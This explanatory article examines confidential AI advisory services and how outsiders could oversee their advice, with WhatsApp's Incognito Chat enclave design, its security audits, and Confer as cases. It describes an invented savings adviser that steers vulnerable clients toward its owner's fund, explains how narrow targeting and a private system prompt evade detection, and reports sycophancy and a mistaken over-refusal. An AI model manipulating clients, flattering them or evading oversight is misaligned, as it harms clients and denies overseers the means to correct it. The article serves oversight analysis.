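# Confidential AI advice and outside oversight of what the system tells its clients

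## What makes AI advice confidential and what oversight would need to see

A confidential AI advisory service answers questions from people or firms about matters such as health, law, money or strategy, and keeps others from reading the exchange. Some services rely on a promise by the company that runs them, while others use a technical design that prevents even the company from reading the text. Both approaches protect the client but also hide the advice from outsiders, so a mistaken, biased or manipulative system may go uncorrected.

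The client is the person or firm that receives the advice. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the operator is the company that runs the service. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is both, while a bank that builds a savings assistant on another company's model is only an operator. An outside overseer is a regulator, court, independent auditor or researcher that belongs to neither the operator nor the client. Outside overseers often depend on the operator or developer for what they see. For example, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each used a tool belonging to Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude, to study about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026.

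Advice is already a common use of these systems. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support. Health use is much more common. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a June 2026 survey, reports that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 18% to get health information that they are uncomfortable talking about. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, more than 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week.

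The best figure for law comes from Britain. For *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, the law-reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. In *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Kemp reported for the polling company Gallup that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had asked an AI tool. Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so this is 13% or 14% of all adults.

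Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used automated analysis to study a random million conversations from March and April 2026. It classified about 6% of the conversations as requests for personal guidance, meaning questions about what the client should do in their own life. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Some clients told Claude they had come because they could not reach or afford a professional.

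### Who can read the conversation

The table runs from the arrangement with the most potential readers to the one with the fewest.

| Arrangement | Who can read the text | What keeps others out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logging | The operator's authorised staff and contractors, for as long as the operator keeps the chat | The operator's own rules |
| Short retention | The operator's authorised staff and contractors, until a deletion date | The operator's rules and its deletion schedule |
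| Zero data retention (ZDR) | Nobody once the answer has gone out, exceptions aside | The operator's promise not to store text that its servers process |
| Sealed processing | The client | Hardware and software that shut the operator out |
| Model on the client's own machine | The client | The text never leaves the machine |

Consumer chatbots usually keep ordinary logs of conversations. OpenAI says on its help page about consumer data that authorised staff or contractors may open a ChatGPT conversation for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve the model. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already detached them from the account or must keep them for security or legal reasons. On the same page, it asks users not to enter sensitive information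 that they would not want reviewed.

A client can choose short retention. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat stays out of the client's history and out of model training, though the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. For firms that build their own products on its models, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. These firms need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, under which OpenAI processes prompts and answers but does not store them afterwards. Anthropic offers some business customers a comparable arrangement, except where the law requires storage or the company needs the text to combat misuse or harm.

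Under ordinary logging, short retention and zero data retention (ZDR), readable text reaches machines that the operator controls, and the operator could copy it. The protection is therefore contractual confidentiality, which rests on the operator's promise not to read or keep conversations that it could read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) uses the word "promise". Such a promise has some value, because text that the operator erased last month cannot leak next month. But an operator can change its terms, an employee can break them, and a court can override them. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) points out that official requests to preserve data defeat both the "delete" button and the temporary-chat setting. Ordinary encryption does not stop the operator from reading conversations either. OpenAI encrypts all ChatGPT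 conversations in transit and in storage, but its authorised staff can still open them because the company can decrypt what it holds.

Sealed processing protects confidentiality with a technical barrier rather than a promise. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE, or enclave), a hardware-isolated part of a server that is meant to be unreadable to the server's owner. The client's device can check exactly which software is running there through a remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware. Meta launched a WhatsApp mode of this type in May 2026, which Christakis describes as confidentiality "by design rather than by promise".

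The obstacle has weaknesses. Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, a blog post, calls an earlier system, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, "a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption". Its security depends on Apple getting a lot of complicated hardware and software right, rather than on mathematics as encryption does. The post still ranks Apple's design well above ordinary servers that employees can presumably log into.

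Running the model on the client's own machine removes the operator's server. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) recommends local processing wherever possible for AI features in encrypted messaging apps. The quality is lower, though, because phones are short of processing power, memory and battery, and the most powerful models do not fit on them.

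Where processing has to happen elsewhere, Knodel and colleagues require that no third party be able to see or use the content, or anything computed from it, without breaking the encryption, and that the system use a client's content only to fulfil that client's requests. They were writing about messaging. Applied literally to advice, their condition would stop an adviser from releasing even a tally of how often it had recommended a given product, because the tally derives from clients' conversations. An operator that publishes such statistics has accepted a looser standard, and whether that standard is good enough depends on what an overseer could do with the numbers.

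### What clients do and what the system tells them

An overseer may want to know what clients do with the system, such as whether anyone is asking for help with a weapon, a fraud or an attack on another person. The overseer may also want to know what the system tells clients and whether its answers are accurate, even-handed and honest. A tool that works for one of these purposes can be useless for the other, even though both seem to require the same text.

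A safety classifier is a program that scores a prompt or answer for signs of a defined kind of harm. Anthropic keeps classifier results even under zero data retention, to enforce its Usage Policy, a set of rules for clients. If a client asks which fund to buy, the classifier may record low scores for violence, fraud and self-harm. Even if these scores are accurate, they contain no information about whether the fund was a good choice, and collecting more of them would not help. Of OpenAI's four reasons for human access, only model improvement bears directly on the quality of answers, and clients can opt out of it. A support request can also reveal bad advice, but only if the client has noticed that something was wrong.

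In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that some serious risks may become visible only across multiple interactions, while its existing checks for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers evaluate each interaction individually. A check that combined one customer's requests might catch an attack spread over many small steps. It would still miss an adviser that treats two groups of clients differently, because detecting this requires comparing answers given to different people.

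Conversely, information that helps outsiders oversee the advice may not help them oversee clients. A count of which funds an adviser recommended to which age groups needs no names, and it would not help anyone find a client who was planning violence. Christakis raises the objection that a provider unable to see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm. This is a real drawback of sealed processing for overseeing clients, but it is less certain to be one for overseeing advice, since an outsider can question the same adviser without opening anybody's chats.

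### Three kinds of fault in advice

Scattered errors, such as a wrong dose in one answer and a missed filing deadline in another, have no common direction. A competent reader can often spot one in a single transcript, and the client has some chance of catching it by asking elsewhere. In the JUSTICE survey, only 6% of the people who used a chatbot for a legal problem relied on it alone, and the average user drew on 3.7 sources. An overseer can get a fair estimate of the error rate from a modest sample.

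A systematic tilt leans the same way across many clients, though any single instance may look fine. One example is sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the client. Claude may be right when it agrees that a client's partner behaved badly, so one such answer does not establish sycophancy. Anthropic graded about 38,000 guidance conversations and found sycophancy in 9% overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% where clients pushed back against Claude's answers and 9% where they did not. No client could have calculated these rates from a single chat history. The figures are somewhat uncertain because another Claude model did the grading and staff checked only a small subset by hand.

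In targeted manipulation, the system gives most clients sound advice and exploits those least likely to object. There is little public evidence of an AI adviser doing this deliberately, but that is weak reassurance because it would be hard to detect. A related pattern can arise without intent. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* cites evidence that chatbots built to be warm are more likely to reinforce false beliefs, and that the people who sound most vulnerable get the least accurate responses.

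In an invented example, an AI savings adviser's owner also sells an investment fund. The fund is one of five that would suit a typical client equally well, so an even-handed adviser would recommend it to one client in five. This adviser recommends it to three in ten. Each time, it truthfully says that the fund is diversified, has fees within the normal range, and fits the client's plans. An expert who read any one transcript would find nothing to object to.

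An overseer needs many transcripts to tell the steering adviser from an even-handed one. In *n* conversations, an even-handed adviser is expected to recommend the owner's fund 0.2*n* times, and chance typically moves that count by about √(*n* × 0.2 × 0.8). With 10 conversations, the expected count is 2, give or take 1.3, so the steering adviser's 3 recommendations could easily be chance. With 1,000 conversations, the expected count is 200, give or take 13, so a count near 300 is too high to attribute to chance.

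The adviser could steer more selectively, raising the rate to three in ten only for the tenth of its clients whose questions suggest that they do not compare fees. The owner's fund would then account for 21% of recommendations across all clients instead of 20%. A sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 210 recommendations of the fund, which is well within chance variation. The overseer would need about 10,000 conversations before the excess reached two and a half times the usual chance variation. An overseer who already knew which clients to look at would need only about 100 of their conversations for equally strong evidence. But identifying those clients requires knowing what they said, so the more narrowly an adviser targets its steering, the more an overseer has to learn about the clients. The calculation also assumes that the overseer knows the fair rate of one in five. In practice,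 someone would have to estimate it from comparable clients or expert judgement.

Sealing the service would not change this steering, because the adviser would favour its owner's fund just as effectively inside an enclave or on the client's laptop. Cryptography Engineering expresses the underlying worry by asking whom an AI agent actually works for, and treats this as a question that no technical choice about privacy settles.

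### The argument and its disputed premises

The conflict between confidentiality and oversight of advice rests on three premises.

1. Clients ask candid questions only if they expect confidentiality.
2. Some faults in advice show only across many conversations.
3. Anyone who can read many conversations can also misuse them, or can come under an order to disclose them.

If all of these claims hold, a service that encourages clients to ask candid questions also hides bias and targeted manipulation in its advice, and anyone who can read enough to find those faults is a danger to the clients.

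The evidence is most mixed for the claim about candour. In its favour, Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026) found that 54% of US adults who never use chatbots gave concern about how their personal information will be used as a major reason. YouGov found that 22% of American adults count the chance to explore health topics privately among the advantages of AI, and 21% count freedom from judgement. Against it, many people already confide in services whose operators can read every word. Among people in the Pew Research Center survey who use chatbots for health information, 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not comfortable. Some of them may be mistaken about how private the exchange is. Christakis argues that people confide in chatbots as though the conversation were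 legally private, when it is not. Others may only want to avoid the reaction of a doctor or a relative, in which case a log on a server would not inhibit them much. None of these surveys tested the claim directly, because none recorded what people left out of their questions.

The arithmetic of the savings adviser makes it hard to deny that some faults show only across many conversations, but people can still dispute whether those conversations must come from real clients. An auditor can make test purchases, posing as a client a thousand times and recording the advice, without opening anyone's chat. This should expose an adviser that steers everybody. To catch one that steers only some clients, the auditor has to guess which clients it singles out and imitate them convincingly. Overseers can also ask clients to share their conversations. When JUSTICE did this, 77 of the 233 people who had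 used a chatbot for a legal problem shared examples, with what the researchers call an obvious selection effect. A client who was steered without noticing has no particular reason to volunteer.

The danger that others will read stored conversations is well documented. In December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give opposing counsel in a copyright case twenty million ChatGPT conversations, most of them, Christakis notes, from people not involved in the case. He also lists leaks through open databases and sharing features. The dispute here is over whether anyone needs to read the conversations to find a pattern in them. A program could count recommendations inside a sealed system and release only the totals, perhaps with differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that the totals reveal almost nothing about any one client. In Anthropic's sycophancy study,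 automated graders did most of the reading, but the company still held the conversations, and a court could have ordered it to produce them.

Law could also reduce the danger. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site, urges policymakers to explore protections like those for health information and attorney-client records, and to require providers to publish how often they open conversation histories. An evidentiary privilege, a rule that keeps certain confidential communications out of court, would protect clients against litigants but would not make the stored text any safer from thieves or careless employees.

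## WhatsApp's Incognito Chat: an assistant its operator cannot read

On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode that lets people question its assistant, Meta AI, without the company being able to read the questions or answers. Meta both develops and operates the assistant. In the announcement, *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), the company lists health issues, loan details and career advice as typical subjects, and promises that nobody can read the conversations, "not even Meta".

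The mode extends Private Processing, a system for running AI models on WhatsApp data that Meta described a year earlier in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). At first the system only summarised messages and suggested wording for new ones. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, point out that questions to Meta AI still reached Meta's servers in readable form, even though Meta cannot read the messages that two people exchange on WhatsApp. Clients who choose Incognito Chat can ask Meta AI questions that Meta cannot read.

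Meta said in May that the mode would reach WhatsApp and the separate Meta AI app "over the coming months", but gave no dates for particular countries. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), published on 18 August, described it as a feature of both apps. Meta also plans Side Chat, which will give a client private help with a conversation between people.

A client on WhatsApp can easily end up in a less protected chat. An incognito session opens from an icon inside the ordinary Meta AI chat, so a client who overlooks the icon stays in the ordinary chat. WhatsApp is also reportedly letting some Android users connect AI agents from other companies. According to NDTV Profit's *WhatsApp Introduces Third-Party AI Agents On Android*, end-to-end encryption does not cover chats with these agents, and those companies may store the chats unencrypted.

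### One question, step by step

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), since revised twice, describes how a request travels. Suppose a client asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets.

Before the phone sends any of that text, it sets up a route to Meta that does not identify the client. It collects an anonymous credential, a token which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without showing which one. It then encrypts a connection request and sends it to a relay owned by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. Fastly can see the phone's internet address but cannot decrypt the request. It removes the address and passes the rest to Meta's gateway, which removes the outer layer of encryption, checks the token and picks an enclave according to region and load. Because the gateway cannot identify the client, an insider who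 wanted one client's questions could not direct them to a machine he had tampered with and would have to compromise the whole system.

The phone then checks the enclave through remote attestation. It sends a random number, and the enclave returns a report that the server's processor has signed with a key unique to that chip. The report ties together the random number, an encryption key the enclave has just generated, and fingerprints of the software running there. (A fingerprint is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file does.) The app traces the signature back to a root key of the chipmaker AMD. It also checks that the infrastructure company Cloudflare has recorded the fingerprints in a public log, and that the software has not expired and is not on Meta's list of withdrawn versions. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.

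The phone sends the question only at this point, encrypted with a key that only the phone and the enclave hold. It also sends the earlier messages in the conversation, because the enclave retains nothing between requests. A coordinating program in the enclave passes the text to one or more models, some of them in other enclaves that it has checked in the same way. Christakis and Swire identify the main model as Muse Spark. The enclave returns the encrypted answer through either the relay or WhatsApp's ordinary chat servers.

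Meta mostly avoids having to delete data from the server by never storing it there. The coordinating program has no database, and Meta has switched off the cache that would let a model reuse its work on one request for the next. On the phone, messages disappear by default when the session ends. Quartz (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that leaving the app or locking the phone ends the session.

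A web search sends some of the conversation's content outside the enclave. When the model searches for current information, it writes a query from the client's question and the surrounding conversation. The enclave sends this query in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and allows at most five per question, so up to 500 characters drawn from the conversation can leave the enclave for each question. The query carries no account name. A query such as "ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets" would not identify anyone, but one that combined a rare illness with a small town might. The client can see each query and can turn searching off, but the answers then rely on what the model learned in training.

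### Who sees what, and whom the client still has to trust

| Party | What it can see | What the client relies on it to do |
|---|---|---|
| The client's phone, running Meta's app | The whole conversation | Carry out the checks correctly |
| Fastly | The phone's internet address and encrypted traffic | Keep its records apart from Meta's |
| Meta's ordinary servers | Encrypted traffic, web-search queries and, for some features, the internet address | Leave the enclaves alone |
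| The enclave | The whole conversation, while it answers | Run only the software in the log, and keep nothing |
| Cloudflare | Fingerprints of software | Record every version that Meta submits |
| AMD and Nvidia | None of the conversation | Make sound chips and guard their signing keys |
| The search company | Search queries, without the client's identity | Not try to work out who asked |

The internet address appears in Meta's row because some features use the relay only to choose an enclave. The phone may then connect to the enclave directly, which can show Meta the address but not the text. Meta does not count collusion with its hardware suppliers among the attacks it tries to stop. Christakis and Swire note that messages between two people do not depend on the enclave hardware, the chipmaker or the relay, because only the two phones ever hold the keys.

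Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, was the forerunner and also relies on enclaves and attestation. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Launches Private Processing* (2025) adds that Apple's system likewise sends requests through a relay, and that Apple publicly released a research environment in late 2024 for outsiders to examine it. Meta instead offers its software to "eligible researchers". *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, an essay that strongly supports the product, complained that this access was still only partly in place. It asked Meta to publish the programs behind the log entries, since a fingerprint is of little use to outsiders without a file to compare it with.

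Meta classes each item it loads into an enclave as "auditable" or "private", and researchers will not be able to read the private items in any case. These include the models and the system prompts, which are the standing instructions the operator gives a model before the client's first question. The log contains their fingerprints, so an outsider could learn what day Meta changed a prompt but not what the new prompt contains. If the savings adviser described earlier ran on this system, the instruction to favour its owner's fund could sit in the private prompt, and the attestation would correctly confirm that the approved prompt was in use.

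### What the auditors examined

Trail of Bits, a security company, spent twelve weeks on the first of two published audits. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues: 8 of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. Before the message features launched, Meta fully fixed 16 of them and partly fixed 4. It chose not to fix the other 8, all low or informational, and explained why.

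The serious flaws show how an attestation can pass while the privacy guarantee fails. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits explains four of them:

- The enclave loaded some configuration files after the hardware had taken its fingerprint. An insider at Meta could have used them to run extra code that copied every message to a secret server.
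- The fingerprint also left out tables that describe the server's hardware to the operating system. False tables could have given a fake device access to the enclave's memory.
- The phone believed the processor's own account of which security updates it had. A compromised processor with old firmware could have claimed to be up to date.
- The attestation contained nothing fresh from the client. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely on a fake server, and phones would have trusted it.

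Meta now validates the configuration files, includes the hardware tables in the checks, and reads the update level from a certificate that AMD signs. It also ties each attestation to one connection, which is why the walk-through includes a random number. Trail of Bits thinks enclaves can support private AI features, but only with great care over details, and it expects other companies to repeat these mistakes. The firm reports that outsiders still have difficulty rebuilding Meta's software exactly, which they must do to confirm that the running program matches the code they have read.

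The other auditor, NCC Group (2025), examined the message-summarisation service. Christakis and Swire put the work at 115 person-days. They report that NCC Group confirmed from the source code that the service keeps no data between requests. They also report that it identified a remaining risk, because the client's anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not pooling what they know.

Both audits date from August 2025, nine months before Meta announced Incognito Chat. They are good evidence about the foundations the chat shares with the older features, weaker evidence about anything added since, and no evidence about the quality of its advice. NCC Group's scope did include the choice of model and the prompts for summarisation and for an "Output Guard" model, so an outside reviewer can inspect a private prompt under an agreement with the operator. Unlike a summary, however, a recommendation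 about a loan or a drug has no original to compare it with and has to be judged against the client's circumstances.

### Attacks on the hardware

With an enclave, the cloud company runs the chip and the chipmaker secures it, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains. One company usually does both jobs. The arrangement works as long as the cloud company cannot defeat the chipmaker's protections, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to do so. Some attacks require physical access to the server to intercept data moving between processor and memory. Others infer secrets from traces that a computation leaves in shared parts of the processor.

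Meta acknowledges that AMD does not promise to stop certain indirect attacks. It also acknowledges that the memory on Nvidia's graphics processors is unencrypted, as are the links between processors when a model needs more than one. Meta argues that the packaging and speed of these parts make interception hard, and that nobody currently sells equipment for tapping the links. Attestation may also lag behind the discovery of flaws. Unmitigated Risk, a blog with a timeline of enclave weaknesses, records that in 2022 vulnerable platforms still counted as trusted months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

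For a client, the guarantee is strong against a curious employee, a stolen backup or a court order for old chats, because there is no stored text to take. It is weaker against a skilled attacker with custody of the servers, which Meta has. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which summarises an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, mainly objects that the foundations are "shaky", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* replies that the remaining risks require sophisticated, large-scale attacks, whereas chats on an ordinary service could be obtained with only a subpoena or an insider's database password. These two positions are compatible. Because the enclave has no archive, a successful attack would capture only conversations that took place while it was running.

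In a September 2026 article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) contrast the mathematical guarantees of end-to-end encryption with AI features that blur the boundary around a private conversation. They worry less about features that run entirely on the device, and they question whether enclaves on a company's servers solve the problem for other features. In its general guidance, EFF asks that AI features in encrypted apps not weaken existing security, and that people have an accessible way to turn them off.

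Those concerns start from conversations between people, and they apply fully to Side Chat, where one person's request can bring in what somebody else wrote. In Incognito Chat, the client has chosen to consult a machine, and the realistic alternative is often a chatbot whose operator keeps readable logs. Knodel and Fábrega, two of the researchers behind the messaging recommendations described earlier, allow for this difference in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* (2025). They conclude that enclaves fall short of what encrypted messaging requires, but improve substantially on processing data in readable form and may suit other settings.

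### Moderation inside the enclave

Christakis and Swire describe two ways a sealed assistant can still refuse a request. Developers train the model itself to decline requests such as one for bomb-making instructions. Separate safety classifiers can also force a refusal when a score crosses a threshold that Meta has set. The model and the classifiers run inside the enclave, where they have the full text. The client receives an encrypted refusal, and Meta's staff never see the question, the score or the reply.

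They name three tools: Llama Guard 2, which checks prompts and answers for harmful content; Code Shield, which looks for insecure computer code; and CyberSec Eval 2, which concerns help with cyberattacks. Their source is an older Meta page about Llama 3, a different family of models from Muse Spark. CyberSec Eval 2 is also a set of tests for measuring models, so it would be odd to run it on live chats. Meta's white paper names none of the three, but it does say that some models in the system may classify their inputs, and its list of logged items includes "thresholds for integrity checks" and an "integrity database" ("integrity" is Meta's usual word for moderation). That is reasonable evidence that classifiers of some kind run in the enclave, but it is unconfirmed which ones they are and what they look for.

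Meta has also tried to stop the results from leaking indirectly. If the enclave sent more data to a classifier, or received a longer reply, whenever a chat was suspicious, someone watching the encrypted traffic could guess the result. Meta says it designed the system so that the company cannot observe the size of this traffic, or other information that would reveal a classifier's output.

Many ordinary chatbots also use a classifier to send suspicious conversations to human reviewers, who in rare cases alert the police. Incognito Chat does not appear to do this. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* defends the omission on the grounds that any conversation that left the enclave for review would become readable text in Meta's possession, which courts, thieves and insiders could then reach. Clients also could not know in advance which words would trigger a review, because a classifier's verdict can change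 with phrasing, context or a model update. Someone asking honestly about a drug interaction might be sent to review, and a determined wrongdoer could avoid it by rewording the request.

This is a good argument about overseeing clients, but it doesn't address oversight of what the assistant tells them. According to the same essay, a Meta representative told Reuters that the assistant would refuse problematic questions or steer "conversations in different directions". Steering is a form of advice. A client might ask how to come off an antidepressant safely, and the assistant might mistake the question for a sign of danger and give only a helpline number. Unless the client reported it, nobody at Meta would learn of the mistake or how often it happened.

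Christakis and Swire add that chatbots commonly block a client for a while after repeated attempts to get round the safeguards, and they think such blocks can also work inside the enclave. Within one session they presumably can, because the phone resends the earlier messages with each new one. Enforcing a block across sessions seems harder, because the enclave keeps no memory of the client.

### Sealed Mode, and what Meta no longer learns

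Two months before the announcement, Christakis had proposed a "Sealed Mode" for chatbots, in which the operator would narrow its own access by design. It has six elements:

1. The operator does not train models on the conversations.
2. No human reviews them, apart from narrow exceptions with the client's consent.
3. Any personalisation stays within the sealed environment.
4. The operator draws no advertising signals from the content.
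5. Strict limits apply to how long anything is kept.
6. Cryptographic protection suits the setting in which the chatbot operates.

Christakis and Swire find that Private Processing broadly delivers all six, and that it goes further than the proposal on personalisation by having none. Meta's public documents did not address advertising, so Christakis and Swire infer their conclusion on it from the fact that a company cannot draw signals from text it cannot read.

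All six elements restrict what the operator takes out of a conversation, but none restricts what it puts in. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* describes a possible future design in which advertisements enter the enclave, software there matches them to the conversation, and only rough totals come out. Such a system could keep every word private, but it would also bring a commercial interest into a client's conversation about loans. An overseer would therefore want to know whether the assistant's answers had started to favour advertisers.

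Under this design, Meta loses some of its usual ways to find faults. Christakis and Swire expect that safety calibration, the discovery of unusual failures and the analysis of how people phrase their questions will become slower and less precise. Social Media Today notes that Meta cannot read the chats even to assess accuracy. Clients can still send Meta a conversation by reporting it, but this helps only with faults they notice.

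Meta already collects simple numbers from inside the enclaves, such as counts of requests and errors, and considers them free of personal data. The same channel could in principle also carry information about the advice, such as how often the assistant recommended a certain product. But Meta describes the existing counts as tools for running the service, and a count of refusals might conflict with its rule against revealing what the classifiers decide.

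The sealed design may even help an auditor who makes test purchases. Because requests arrive without a name, Meta cannot recognise the auditor's account and give it better answers. The assistant also has no memory of earlier sessions, so it cannot profile a vulnerable client over several months, and any targeting has to rely on the current session. The data that WhatsApp lists for a request still includes the language, the time zone and the country code of the phone number, so an auditor would have to vary these as well as the questions.

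Incognito Chat also has drawbacks for the client, since it handles only text and each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. This is a minor nuisance for someone with a single question about ibuprofen. But a client who is managing a chronic illness or preparing a lawsuit has to explain the whole situation again each time, and may get worse advice if they leave something out.

### How far the comparison with encrypted messaging holds

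Governments and technology companies have argued about encrypted messages since the 1990s. Police say encryption hides evidence of serious crime, and defenders of encryption answer that giving police access would weaken everyone's security. Christakis and Swire present arguments for and against the view that Incognito Chat raises a new problem.

The argument that Incognito Chat raises a new issue starts from who writes the messages. Ordinary WhatsApp carries messages between two people, whereas in Incognito Chat Meta's own product writes half of the conversation. A state that demands access is therefore asking a company to keep the ability to read its clients' dealings with its own product, rather than to expose messages between other people. Christakis and Swire also see a gap in accountability with no real parallel in messaging, because the operator "originates content it cannot inspect".

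The opposing view is that the two situations are alike in structure, because in both a company has chosen to make content unreadable to itself, clients have chosen to use the service, and unsealed alternatives remain on the market. On that view, the decisive question is still proportionality: whether the benefit to investigators of forcing a company to keep conversations readable justifies the loss of privacy and security for the great majority of clients, in whom the police have no interest. Swire and two co-authors have long argued that investigators have plenty of other evidence, including location records, device data and cloud backups.

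For overseeing clients, the second view seems stronger. A person planning an attack is equally hidden whether he confides in a friend or an assistant, and opening everybody's conversations would do similar harm in either case. But law-enforcement bodies would still lose evidence. Christakis and Swire expect them to cite cases from Tumbler Ridge in Canada and from Strasbourg in which chatbot conversations became evidence about violent threats, and to object that an operator that cannot read the chats cannot alert anyone. They expect Meta to reply that the model and the classifiers still provide protection inside the enclave. That protection may prevent some harm, but it does not replace the lost evidence.

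Who wrote a message matters more when the aim is to oversee advice. A friend who gives bad advice over WhatsApp can remember it and answer for it, but Meta has no record of what Meta AI says in an incognito session. eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise such a system. The missing record may also reduce Meta's legal liability. Although Meta cannot inspect individual answers, it holds the model and the prompts, and can run test questions through them, or let an outsider do so, as often as it likes. This changes the answer to the proportionality question, because such testing may provide much, though not all, of the benefit of oversight without the main loss of privacy.

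A client who has been harmed needs the specific answer that the assistant gave. The client's phone receives that answer in readable form, so the enclave doesn't prevent the client from keeping it, but WhatsApp separately chose to make messages disappear by default. Clients can export a report of their dealings with Private Processing, including the responses and the attestation data, but only if they have turned the function on, and the report omits the text of messages that are no longer available. Its signatures authenticate the hardware and software, not the wording of the answer, so a sceptical court or regulator would want a signed transcript before relying on the report.

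## Confer and the proposal to monitor models instead of users

Confer is a private chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messenger Signal and designed the encryption protocol that WhatsApp also uses. Confer seals every conversation, whereas Meta seals only those for which the client chooses that mode. Marlinspike argues that AI companies should stop monitoring their clients and monitor the models instead. If that worked, overseers could check the advice without opening anyone's chats, and much of the conflict between confidentiality and oversight would disappear.

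### What a client of Confer can check

heise's *Confer*, a news report on the launch, describes how a client signs up. The client creates a passkey, a login credential that the device protects with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. The device derives further encryption keys from the passkey and keeps them, so the company cannot use them. It encrypts each question before sending it. The model runs on a server, inside an enclave of the same general kind as Meta's.

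Unlike Incognito Chat, Confer keeps a history. The company stores conversations encrypted under a key that stays on the client's device, according to Briefly's *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*. A court that seized the company's storage should therefore get only unreadable text, while a client who received bad advice can still reopen the chat and show someone the answer. This is close to a client-held log, where the client controls both the storage and the keys, but Confer owns the storage and could lose or delete the record.

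The client can also check the server's software, using a method explained in openinertia's *Confer Image*, a public copy of the code that builds the server's disk. The build is reproducible, so anyone who runs it on the same code should get an identical disk. A fingerprint of the whole disk goes into the command that starts the server, and the hardware records that command as the enclave boots. As on WhatsApp, the client's app checks this record against a public log before it trusts the enclave. Few clients will rebuild a server disk themselves. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal’s founder is building a private chatbot* notes that this kind of checking is for "those with the know-how", so everyone else relies on those people to do it.

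Identifying the model that answers is harder. The server disk includes vLLM, a general-purpose program for running language models, but the disk's documentation does not name the model that vLLM loads. In January 2026 heise found no definitive answer either, but assumed that Confer used an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. According to InfoCity's *Создатель Signal представил чат-бота Confer с упором на приватность пользователя* (2026), the chatbot answers that it was developed independently and is not based on any known model. This is weak evidence, because a model can easily be wrong about its own origins and an operator can instruct it what to reply. There is also more than one model to identify, since InfoCity reports that free clients get a "basic" model and 20 messages a day, while a $35 plan offers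 "advanced" models with personalisation.

Attestation does not necessarily show which model is running. Tinfoil, a competitor, explains in its documentation that attestation proves which code and settings were present when the enclave started, but that a server usually loads the model's weights afterwards. Tinfoil therefore gives the weights their own fingerprint and lists the models it serves by name. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, found that the attestation of Venice, another private service, covered neither the weights nor the software that serves them. Confer may have closed this gap, but a client who does not know the model's name still cannot look up anyone's tests of it.

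This omission fits poorly with Marlinspike's own standards. Gizmodo's *Signal’s Founder Turns His Attention to AI’s Privacy Problem* reports his view that a chatbot's interface should accurately reflect what happens underneath. He also fears that companies will use what people confide to chatbots for persuasive advertising. In a quote published by heise, he compares this to a third party paying a therapist to convince a patient of something. Sealing conversations keeps advertisers from learning what users confide, but it does not reveal who trained the model or what instructions it has.

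Confer offers some evidence on whether confidentiality makes people more candid. InfoCity reports that, according to Marlinspike, clients have told him of vitally important conversations they had not dared to have with ChatGPT. This is more direct than anything recorded in the surveys discussed earlier, but these are anecdotes from the service's founder, with no indication of how many clients they represent.

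### The argument for watching models

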